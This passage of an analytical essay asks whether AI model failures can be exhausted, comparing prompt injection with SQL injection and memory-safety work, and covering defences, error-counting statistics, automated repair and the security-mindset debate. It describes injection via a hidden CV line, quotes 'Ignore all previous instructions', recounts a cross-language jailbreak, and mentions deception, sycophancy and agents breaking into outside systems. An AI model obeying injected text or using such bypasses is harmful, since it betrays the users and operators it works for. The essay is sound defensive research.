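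Over a long series of repairs, harmful spillover probably matters more than helpful spillover, because the pool of failures can shrink only if earlier repairs survive later ones and the model stays useful enough to be worth repairing. Only a small minority of software fixes fail or cause new problems, but in the one test here that applied several repairs to the same model, later patches undid a large part of the first. The clearest evidence of helpful spillover comes from a problem that researchers had just created, and nobody has shown that light training against a few ordinary jailbreaks removes unreported ones as thoroughly.

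The difference between local and global repairs therefore weakly supports the view that trained models' failures do not run out. The support would be stronger if whole models, not only short prefixes, lost earlier repairs in this way. It would disappear if most jailbreaks shared a few internal causes, as the harmful answers in GPT-4o did.

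## Prompt injection and SQL injection: closing a whole class of flaws

All the model repairs described so far started from failures that somebody had found or could generate. Programmers sometimes have a better option, class elimination, which also removes the flaws nobody has found. The standard example is the remedy for SQL injection. Prompt injection looks like the same problem, so it is natural to hope for a similar remedy.

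### Two attacks that look alike

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a library's website shows members their loans when they type their name. The program pastes the name into a command and sends it to the database:

```
SELECT * FROM loans WHERE member = 'Okafor'
```

An attacker types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead of a name, and the database receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM loans WHERE member = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
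```

The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition holds for every row, and the attacker sees everybody's loans.

With a *parameterised query*, the program sends the command with a placeholder (`member = ?`) and sends the name separately. The database parses the command before it fills in the name, so it treats `x' OR 'a'='a` as a member's name and finds no match. The programmer doesn't need to anticipate what attackers will type, because nothing sent as the name can become part of the command.

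A program built on a language model also combines the developer's instructions with text from elsewhere. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that prompts a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV instructing the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may do so. This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which the attacker never uses the system himself but writes text that it will process.

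David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published his post in December 2025. He wrote it because colleagues who knew web security well kept assuming that prompt injection and SQL injection were the same kind of problem. Two years earlier, the NCSC had suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

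He argues that a database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the difference, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Chat systems mark where the developer's instructions end and other text begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model treats them as boundaries only to the extent that it was trained to. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary.

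David C first writes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and later that the risk can't be mitigated at all. His argument supports only the weaker claim, because it describes how current models work.

### What the NCSC advises

David C suggests treating the model as a *confused deputy*, a component with special privileges that an outsider tricks into misusing them. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so developers should assume that an attacker may take control of the model and limit what it can do.

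In practice this means using ordinary code to restrict the model's actions, whatever the model outputs. David C likes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. So a model that reads email from strangers should have only the tools that the developer would give a stranger.

He recommends marking outside text as data to make attacks harder. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He also advises logging failed attempts to use tools, since attackers usually need practice before they succeed. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains, he thinks it may be a poor use for a language model.

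The history of SQL injection shows that even a complete remedy works only if people adopt it. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of break-ins.

### Android's change of language

The best measurements of eliminating a class of flaws come from Google's Android operating system and concern memory errors, such as Heartbleed, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. In C and C++, programmers have to write many of the checks themselves, and they sometimes forget. A memory-safe language such as Rust does the checking for them. Programmers have to mark code that does something unusual as unsafe, but most of Rust's checks still apply to it.

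The Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old code alone. According to Google (2024), memory errors made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) reports that the number of these vulnerabilities fell from 223 to a projected 36. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that their share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

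Memory-safe languages closed off one class of vulnerability in Android but did little about the others, which rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024 if the shares and the counts describe the same records.

Vander Stoep also reports that Android's developers have found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and they fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, against roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, but even if the true rate were five times as high, it would still be about a thousandth of the rate for C and C++. Developers also had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, so the safer language didn't make their changes less reliable.

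Google's explanation for the fall is that vulnerabilities decay. People keep finding and fixing the flaws in old code, so most of the remaining ones are in code that is new or recently changed. If a vulnerability survives for τ years on average, the share still present after a years is exp(−a/τ). Google calculates that five-year-old code has a vulnerability density 3.4 times lower than new code, using lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in open-source software, or 7.4 times lower using lifetimes from Android and the browser Chromium. Working backwards gives the other figures in this table:

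| Lifetimes taken from | Average lifetime | Half-life | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software | 4.1 years | 2.8 years | 29% | 9% |
| Android and Chromium | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 14% | 2% |

Rescorla's best case for depletion, a half-life of 2.5 years, lies between the two.

Android's improvement therefore needed depletion as well as class elimination. In Faghani's equation, the new languages reduced η, the rate at which developers add vulnerabilities. Ordinary finding and fixing then reduced the number left in the old code. Google simulated a program that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to move its new code to safe languages. In the simulation, memory-safety vulnerabilities fell sharply even while unsafe code was still growing.

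The claim about decay is less well supported than the claim about new code. In Ozment and Schechter's OpenBSD data, the decline was slower than exponential. A half-life calculated from reports describes only the flaws people could find with the tools they had, and the surge of decade-old severe bugs in 2026 suggests that harder-to-find flaws remained. In November 2026 Google fixed a critical buffer overflow in an Android C++ file whose copyright notice dates from 2017, according to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026). It is unclear when the flaw entered the file.

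Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 ways of coping with AI-driven bug hunting and rated it strong for only one, memory-safe languages. They add that this evidence concerns new code. Language models have so far translated programs of at most a few thousand lines from C into safe Rust, so nobody yet knows how to eliminate memory-safety flaws from the large body of old code.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

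Language models have no equivalent of Rust, but researchers are trying to teach them the distinction between commands and data that databases enforce. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an *instruction hierarchy*, which settles conflicts between instructions by giving their sources one of three ranks. They trained GPT-3.5 on invented examples of such conflicts to obey the higher-ranked source.

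Later work has added levels to the instruction hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, which makes ten pairs of levels, and the model has to learn which level takes priority in each pair. The training treats a violation near the top of the ranking as worse than one near the bottom. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a dataset for training the most advanced models to follow an instruction hierarchy.

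StruQ, a method by Chen and colleagues, comes closer to a parameterised query. It reserves certain marker tokens for the developer and trains the model to follow only the instructions in the developer's part of the input, as *ResumeShield* (2026) and *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) explain. An attacker cannot forge the reserved markers, which closes one route completely, but whether the model ignores an instruction in the data part still depends on training. Other researchers attach each token's rank to the numbers that represent the token inside the model.

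*ResumeShield* describes this kind of fine-tuning as the strongest available evidence that separate channels work. It also points out that the method requires training the model, which most companies that rent one can't do.

Training can make prompt injection rarer without making it impossible. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that for 22 months, until July 2024, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" was enough to override the developer's instructions in OpenAI's leading models. OpenAI then adopted the instruction hierarchy to stop this, but the paper reports that attackers found other ways to exploit the same confusion over whose instructions to follow. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence, have since bypassed eight defences that researchers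 had evaluated.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, claims that no amount of training can fully prevent prompt injection. It offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible when a model represents instructions and data in the same space and nothing enforces a separation between them. Even if the proof is correct, it does not apply to architectures that enforce a separation. The preprint compares models with ordinary computers, which also keep code and data in the same memory. Computers became safer through a combination of changes to hardware, operating systems and languages, each of which closed only some routes of attack.

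### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The other approach assumes that the model can mistake data for instructions and enforces the separation outside it. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) convert untrusted text into a small set of data types with limited content before it can influence the rest of the system. Text reduced to a number or a choice from a fixed list can't carry an injected instruction.

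A recruiter using this plan might have one model read the CV and fill in a form with two fields: years of experience, from 0 to 50, and one of four levels of education. A second model, which never sees the CV, decides whom to interview. The candidate's hidden line can still make the first model fill in the form incorrectly, but the form has only 204 possible versions, and none of them contains an instruction to the second model. At worst, the candidate gets credit for 50 years of experience, which he could also have claimed by lying on the CV.

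Jacob and colleagues report that designs of this kind systematically prevented prompt injection in several case studies and remained useful. They chose the case studies themselves, so the results don't show how many real tasks the method suits. But the protection comes from the types and needs no list of known attacks, so it is class elimination in the same sense as a parameterised query. It also works with any language model, including one a company can't retrain.

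Some tasks don't fit this approach. A recruiter who wants a summary of a CV, for example, has to let free text through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) raises two further difficulties. First, a precise rule would have to find the instructions inside the data and decide which of them the model should follow. Sometimes the model should follow them, as when a user asks an assistant to do what a colleague's email requests, whereas a database never needs to run a customer's name as a command. Second, false data can do harm even when the model follows no outside instruction, for instance by putting the wrong account number into a payment.

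### Safety without a boundary to enforce

Even perfect separation would not prevent most of the failures in the earlier cases. An adversarial image contains no instruction. In a jailbreak, the forbidden request usually comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that a jailbreak can count as a failure of the hierarchy when it makes the model break a higher-ranking rule. But to apply a rule against helping with weapons, the model has to judge whether a request is about weapons, and it can't do that just by knowing who wrote the request.

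Williams-King and colleagues argue that model safety lacks the principles that let software developers close off classes of flaws. They compare prompt injection with memory corruption, because in both cases the attacker can write almost anything and the system may treat it as a command. For decades, researchers invented protections for C and C++ and attackers got around them. Williams-King and colleagues conclude that defenders can't win this contest without a clear boundary between code and data, and do better to move to an environment that has one.

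They also argue that safety training comes too late. A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text and only then teaches it to refuse, using examples that cover far fewer inputs than the model can respond to. In one of their tests, GPT-4o refused a Japanese version of a question about breaking into a car, but answered when they added a request, also in Japanese, to reply in English. They suspect that the safety training covered both languages but not questions in one with answers in the other. A developer could add such examples, but the next attacker would look for another untrained combination.

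They predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers adopt more principled defences. Jailbreak filters have since made attacks on a few topics much slower, though experts have still broken through. The principled approaches they recommend include having simple, trustworthy code check a proof that a proposed action is safe, and estimating the probability of harm so that the system can act cautiously. They concede that the most important properties, such as human intentions, are hard to define precisely enough to prove anything about them. Parameterised queries avoid this difficulty because the database only has to separate the value from the rest of the message, and never has to determine whether the value is harmful.

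This difference between databases and models moderately strengthens the case that models' failures don't run out. Android's developers could stop adding one class of flaw and let the old ones dwindle, but model developers have no known way to keep retraining from producing a model that confuses data with instructions. The support is only moderate because the lack of a fix for the whole class doesn't show how many failures there are. Some system designs can also already block prompt injection in tasks where the untrusted text can be reduced to a few fixed data types, however many attacks would work on the model itself.

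## Lists of recurring model errors: many failures of few kinds

Nobody has a remedy like the parameterised query for most failures of trained models, so the number of failures matters, and that number depends on what people count. The strongest argument that a model's failures can run out is that, although the inputs that cause them are endless, the failures fall into a few kinds.

### Inputs, kinds and fixes

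Suppose a shop's chat assistant gives 10,000 wrong answers in a month, which the staff sort into 12 kinds, such as arithmetic slips and out-of-date prices. Connecting the assistant to a calculator and the current price list eliminates 9,000 of them. By Geer's definition, the flaws are dense if the shop corrects one answer at a time and sparse if it makes these two fixes.

In a program, each kind of bug usually has its own fix. In a model, one fix can stop several kinds of error, as when a calculator prevents mistakes with sums, dates and units. One kind of error can also need more than one fix. People see the cyclic attacks on KataGo as a single kind, but each round of retraining stopped only some of them. Image classifiers make errors on slightly altered versions of almost every image, and even these errors could share a few causes.

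Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, separate four things that people often mix up when they count a language model's errors:

| Level | What people count | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Single failures | 10,000 wrong answers |
| L2 | Categories that reviewers choose | 12 labels |
| L3 | Underlying kinds, which nobody can observe directly | Unknown |
| L4 | Fixes | 2 |

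They base their argument on the reviewers' categories because surveys report those, and they use the categories as a rough guide to the underlying kinds. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how good a guide the categories are.

### Surveys with short lists

The surveys that Arbuzov and colleagues collect mostly sort errors into 8 to 20 categories. ErrorAtlas sorts the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories, and most of the failures fall into a few of them. Another survey sorts 304,865 errors that 15 models made on mathematical word problems into 15 to 20 categories. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, two categories cover 86 per cent of the failures of 14 models.

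The programming result is weaker than it looks, because the larger of its two categories covers almost every way of writing a wrong program. That category, AssertionError, accounts for 64 per cent of failures, and Python reports it when a program runs but gives an answer that fails a test. The other category, NameError, means that the program used an undefined name. This is much closer to a single kind of mistake, and a targeted repair cut it from 22.7 to 2.3 per cent.

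Repairs provide better evidence than the lists. Arbuzov and colleagues gathered 28 published results in which one tool or technique sharply reduced one type of error. In one, a model wrote Python code to do the calculations in school mathematics problems. Calculation errors fell from 30 per cent of its failures to none, and nearly all the remaining failures came from faulty reasoning or misread questions.

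Seven of the 28 results use class elimination. *Constrained decoding*, for example, blocks every token that would break a required format, so the model cannot produce a malformed answer. This works for formats, program syntax and formal proofs because ordinary code can check them. It does not help when a model misunderstands what the user wants. Arbuzov and colleagues identify no adequate remedy for four of ErrorAtlas's 17 categories, and these four mostly involve choosing the wrong thing to do.

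### How quickly new kinds appear

Arbuzov and colleagues propose that the number of kinds found grows with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. If K is the number of kinds found after T failures, then

K ≤ A + σ·ln T

until K reaches the total number of kinds that exist. They set A to zero and use ErrorAtlas's 17 categories from roughly 10,000 failures, which gives σ ≈ 1.85. If discovery keeps pace with this limit, ten times as many failures reveal only about four more kinds. Finding ten more kinds takes about 220 times as many failures.

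One survey cannot establish this curve. The number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length, a pattern called Heaps' law, and Arbuzov and colleagues accept that this is what usually happens when a few types are common and many are rare. A curve of that form can also pass through 17 kinds at 10,000 failures:

| Failures examined | Kinds found, logarithmic growth | Kinds found, power-law growth |
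|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 | 17 |
| 100,000 | 21 | 35 |
| 1 million | 26 | 70 |
| 100 million | 34 | 289 |

For the 304,865 mathematical errors, the logarithmic curve gives 23 kinds and the power law gives 49. The survey's 15 to 20 categories are closer to the logarithmic estimate. But different people drew up those categories for a different subject, and reviewers may keep a list short so that others can use it, no matter how many errors they read.

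Arbuzov and colleagues concede that each of these surveys gives only a final count, not a discovery curve. To measure a curve, researchers would take the failures of a single deployment, draw random samples of increasing size, and count the kinds in each. They say nobody had published such a measurement for any list of language-model errors.

### A finite list for a narrow job

Their main claim applies only to a narrow deployment, which they call a patch, where the tasks, users, formats, reference documents, rules and standards for a correct answer stay fixed over some period. Reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction is a different patch from reviewing contracts from several. They argue that the list of kinds of error within a patch is finite, or grows so little that developers can treat it as finite. They describe this as an assumption, supported by evidence that models behave differently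 in different fields.

If it holds, a few fixes would remove most of the errors. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that fixing the m most common of C kinds removes a share ln m / ln C of the errors. With 17 kinds, five fixes remove 57 per cent and ten remove 81 per cent. The flaws would then be sparse, and Bishop and Bloomfield's bound could apply with kinds in place of faults, as long as each fix removed its whole kind without affecting the others.

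Arbuzov and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for a model that anyone can use for anything. If new failures keep appearing that fixes for earlier ones don't cover, no finite list of fixes can cover them all. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that this follows almost directly from the definition. The result also concerns the worst case. Infinitely many kinds of failure could remain uncovered and still be so rare in total that ordinary users almost never encounter them.

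An attacker looks for those rare kinds of error and needs only one. She also isn't limited to the deployment's usual tasks. If a list of a bank assistant's errors is drawn from customers who asked only about banking, it may miss the kinds that appear when someone asks for something else. The surveys mostly concern accidental errors in subjects such as mathematics and programming, so they are weak evidence about jailbreaks.

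### Estimating what the list lacks

Developers can estimate how much their list is missing without assuming any growth curve. The *Good-Turing estimate* of missing mass, which also served for KataGo's attackers, is s/n, with s kinds seen exactly once among n observations. The statistician I. J. Good published it and credited it to Alan Turing. Here are 40 invented reports about a program and 40 about a chat assistant:

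| Program: what went wrong | Assistant: how users got a forbidden answer | Reports of each |
|---|---|---|
| Crash at sign-in | Request told as a story | 15 |
| Lost file | Request in another language | 11 |
| Garbled printout | Role play | 8 |
| Frozen search | Request in code | 3 |
| Three other kinds | Three other kinds | 1 each |

In both cases three kinds appear once, so the estimate is 3/40, or 7.5 per cent. This works because a report differs in kind from the other 39 only if its kind appears once in the table. Three of the 40 reports would therefore have introduced a new kind if they had arrived last.

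If a program or a model fails once in 100 uses and developers completely fix all seven kinds of failure, it should then fail about once in 1,300 uses. This works only if each fix is local and stops every variant of its kind, which developers can expect more often with a program than with a model.

The estimate also depends on how people define a kind, as it did for KataGo. If reviewers treat the 15 stories as 15 different jailbreaks, the estimate rises to 45 per cent.

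Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the estimate to software that is about to be released and warn against using it on public bug archives. People usually file each bug only once, however many users encounter it, so nearly every bug appears once and the estimate is close to 100 per cent. An archive that spans many releases also mixes different programs. Developers need data that record each encounter, such as automatic crash reports. The reports also have to be independent. If one jailbreak spreads online and thousands of people copy it, the list will look more complete than it is.

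Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call s/n an upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on average. They simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports. The estimate averaged 29.3 per cent and the true missing mass 27.7 per cent, but the estimate was too low in 47 per cent of the simulations. They also describe it as the share of users who will meet a new bug. But if every observation is a bug report, s/n estimates the share of *reports* that will be new, because users who had no trouble are not counted.

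Repairs can make the estimate out of date. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that bugs hidden behind other bugs don't harm the estimate because nobody can reach them, but this is true only until developers fix the bug in front. The 15 people who crashed at sign-in never saw the next screen, and once they can sign in, they might all hit the same bug there. Retraining a model can change its failures more widely, so developers would need a new sample after each update.

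### Forecasting failures from small tests

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's *elicitation probability*. A test of 100 prompts with one answer each may show no failures even if every prompt has some chance of causing one. If 100,000 people each send a prompt with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance that at least one person gets a harmful answer is 63 per cent.

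Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability of every prompt in a small test and look at the highest ones. As the number of prompts grows, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a roughly constant factor for each tenfold increase. They fit this trend to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a chance of one in a million (six zeros) and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000 (four zeros). The number of zeros has fallen by a third, and continuing the trend gives this forecast:

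| Number of prompts | Highest chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method.

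Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and checked them for a key ingredient. The forecasts remained fairly accurate, but sampling takes far more computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure a single prompt's risk with less computation, by sampling from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers and then correcting for the steering.

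The forecasts assume that test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in actual use. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their prompts after seeing how the model responds, and their largest forecasts covered only about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. The method can show that a model will fail more often as more people use it, but not whether those failures will be of kinds that developers already know.

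### Automated repair of ten known failures

Even if the list of kinds is short, developers need a fix for each. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find such fixes. The study, from Anthropic and its fellows programme, covered ten failures, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and read one another's results.

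Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five public tests. For each test, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

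The agents found a useful method for each of the ten failures, but none disappeared. The best method closed 82 per cent of the gap for deception and 26 per cent for sycophancy. Every leading method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. In a separate audit, another model invented new conversations and a judge rated the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The selected method cut the rating from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection, but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception.

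The clearest side effect was on following detailed instructions, where scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures. Each drop was within the margin of error, but drops in all ten are unlikely to be due to chance. The check was also loose, since Chen and colleagues usually rejected a method only if it lost more than 11 to 13 points.

The unseen tests show that the fixes worked beyond the tests used to develop them, but not that they worked on other failures. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose unseen tests with the same underlying cause, so a fix for a model that lies under pressure, for example, did not have to work on one that lies because someone tells it to. The main experiments also did not check whether fixing one failure made another worse.

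In another experiment, agents worked on prompt injection with only one test. Their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that test, but on two other prompt injection tests it closed the gap by 2 per cent and widened it by 12 per cent. Three teams that each worked on a different jailbreak test also improved on their own test, but the average change on the others was close to zero. Although "jailbreak" is a single entry on a list of failures, a fix developed against one sample of jailbreaks may not cover the rest.

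Chen and colleagues also ran agents for a week on all ten of a slightly different set of failures at once, using models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The average harm rating fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the larger. Repairs seldom made one failure much worse while improving another, which is good evidence against the fear that developers would only replace one kind of failure with another. The trade-off was with helpfulness, since 69 of the 73 rejected attempts for the smaller model made it refuse too many harmless requests. The highest-scoring of these 69 scored more than twice as high on safety as the best accepted attempt. PatchBench found the same kind of over-repair.

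For the larger model, the agents found their best method 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later attempts beat it. Progress stalled while the model still misbehaved often, though Chen and colleagues think a better method may exist. These runs used the same type of audit to guide the agents and to judge the result, so they lack the independent check that the main experiments had.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65 per cent of the gap in the audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains survive extensive further training. Later training could undo them, as patches on Llama 2 undid one another.

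An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so repairing known failures may soon be cheap. But the agents need a test to measure improvement, and Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as a main obstacle. In the example of the 40 reports, agents could address the seven listed kinds but not the 7.5 per cent of failures that belong to kinds nobody has seen.

This evidence moderately supports the view that a trained model's failures can run out when they are accidental errors in a narrow, unchanging task. The support would be strong if someone measured a discovery curve in such a deployment and saw it level off. The support is weak for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose inputs outside the list, and a fix for one sample of attacks may not stop the next.

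## The dispute over security mindset: is anyone searching for the failures?

Attackers are a familiar danger to a bank's chat assistant, and an attacker needs only one failure that the developer hasn't listed. Some people worry more about what an advanced AI system might do by itself, and they disagree about whether that problem includes an attacker. If it doesn't, the history of software security may be the wrong comparison.

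### Inputs chosen to break the system

The best-known case for the comparison comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. His *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) is a dialogue between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist. Amber asks why preventing break-ins should be harder than preventing crashes, since in both cases the program does something its programmer didn't intend.

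Coral imagines a program that reads one kilobyte at a time, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs, and supposes that it misbehaves on 10^100 of them. Those are such a small fraction that a computer trying a billion random inputs a second since the Big Bang, about 10^27 in total, would almost certainly never have hit one, but someone who understands the program may still find one.

Coral adds that the "optimization" matters more than the searcher's hostility, because any process that systematically favours strange outcomes can reach states that accidents never would. Yudkowsky therefore thinks the lesson applies to AI, where the process could be the system's own pursuit of a goal.

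He separates "ordinary paranoia" from what Schneier named the *security mindset*. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the file of users' passwords, then encrypts it, then hides the key. Coral would store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is very hard to reverse. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash, so an attacker who reads the file still can't log in with what it contains. This removes the assumption that nobody can read the file.

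Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. He argues that developers should build a system that stops after a set amount of improvement and waits for approval, so they don't have to guess how fast it could improve itself. They should also never let a system run a search that would hurt people if it found something. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is about systems so new that their builders have to invent good practice because they can't look it up.

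### Twenty years of the same hole

A professional security tester who writes as elspood listed lessons for AI in *Security Mindset* (2022). One organisation hired elspood to attack its website every year, and every year the same input field allowed cross-site scripting. Each time, the organisation had extended its filter to block the previous year's attack text, so elspood wrote a different one. The correct fix was to encode the site's output so that browsers would display it rather than run it.

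This was ordinary software with one fault, yet it behaved like a language model that keeps falling to new jailbreaks. The attacks seemed endless because each repair blocked one attack without fixing the fault. Repeated jailbreaks are therefore weak evidence that a model's failures have no common cause, since developers may be blocking individual jailbreaks without fixing a cause they share. However, model developers can't look up the right repair as the web developers could.

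elspood still recommends keeping lists of attacks, because the software industry needed many examples of cross-site scripting before it understood the correct fix. The post warns that AI researchers may not get many examples of the worst failures. It also gives a rough success rate for class elimination. After years of work on the problem, elspood had found ways to make about 80 per cent of web application vulnerabilities impossible for a developer to introduce. The estimate comes from one person's experience, as does the guess that few substantial programs could survive a year of million-dollar rewards for bugs without a payout.

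### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 per cent, argued in a long 2023 reply to Yudkowsky that most fields are unlike computer security. He said that if the security mindset were useful in many fields, far more people would have learned it. To illustrate, he imagined a parenting book that promised provable control over a child's goals. A commenter who lived with three small children offered childproofing as a counterexample.

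Pope also described ways neural networks differ from programs and rockets. Researchers can join parts of separately trained networks without further training. They can also double a network's size or its training data, change nothing else, and usually get a better network, whereas a rocket with a doubled fuel tank explodes. Someone in a related discussion added that flipping one bit in a program will probably crash it, while deleting random parameters does little to a language model.

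These observations are sound, but they concern changes that nobody chose to cause harm. Image classifiers also tolerate random noise, yet they fail when an attacker calculates the changes.

Pope mainly argues that training has no opponent. A security product that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. A training method that produces an AI with good values 99 per cent of the time is close to a full solution, because gradient descent won't adapt to defeat it. The arithmetic supports this distinction. An attacker who makes 300 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, while a developer who trains one model takes the 1 per cent risk once.

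The risk stays at 1 per cent only if nothing favours the bad outcome. If a developer trains a hundred versions and keeps the one with the best test score, and badly behaved versions tend to score better, the developer has unintentionally searched for bad behaviour.

Pope accepts that users attack deployed models, and that ChatGPT's good behaviour in ordinary conversations fails against a clever prompter. He doesn't think this makes the model's values bad, since any person, however moral, would act badly under enough pain or starvation. He cares more about whether the system moves towards inputs that would make it act badly or away from them, and he thinks an AI that wants to avoid them is much easier to build than one that resists them all. His evidence was what ChatGPT and GPT-4 said about being manipulated, after he had adjusted the prompts. A model's statement about how it would protect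 itself is weak evidence that it would do so.

### Training and what it produces

The most useful exchange in the comments was about what might be searching for failures. A commenter wrote that security differs from other software engineering because the system is "thinking back", and that with artificial intelligence the intelligence is inside the system. Pope replied that the mathematical laws that govern training aren't thinking back. He agreed that a misaligned AI would think back, and that the security mindset would suit anyone facing one, but he thought researchers should aim never to create one.

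The commenter accepted that training is neutral but described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well. In this view, whether the result is hostile depends mainly on the scoring rule and the data. Pope and the commenter disagreed about how many scoring rules lead to a safe system. Pope thought large pretrained models had made enormous progress at inferring what people want from limited instructions. The commenter thought most scoring rules would not lead to a safe system, so a developer needs the security mindset to choose one that does. An onlooker pointed out that "training isn't thinking back" and "the minds that training creates aren't thinking back" are separate claims, and Pope's evidence bears mainly on the first.

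In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke into outside systems, which makes it harder to assume that only people search for weaknesses.

Other commenters argued over evidence. One complained that people in security get credit for every danger they name and lose none for false alarms, and said they should earn credit only after demonstrating a failure. Others cited adversarial images, jailbreaks and the defeats of Go programs. The sceptics replied that almost none of these showed an AI with bad goals. KataGo lost to an opponent that people had trained to beat it, so that case doesn't settle whether a model will search for failures when no opponent exists.

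### What changes when somebody searches

The failure rate in ordinary use is what matters when no one is searching for failures. If a model misbehaves on one request in ten million, a service that handles a million requests a day will have a failure about every ten days. Repairs that remove half of the failing inputs double that interval, assuming all the failing inputs were equally common.

Suppose a searcher can learn from each query which half of the remaining inputs contains a failure. She can then narrow ten million inputs down to one with 24 queries, and removing half of the failures adds only about one more. Real searchers learn less from each attempt. An attacker who learns nothing has to guess at random, so removing half of the failures doubles the work. The benefit of removing some of the failures therefore depends on how much a searcher can learn from near misses.

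Pope and Yudkowsky could agree with all of this and still disagree about AI, because they differ on whether training creates something that searches for failures. Researchers can answer part of that question by rewarding a model for results and watching whether it starts to exploit gaps in the rules.

### Loopholes under constant patching

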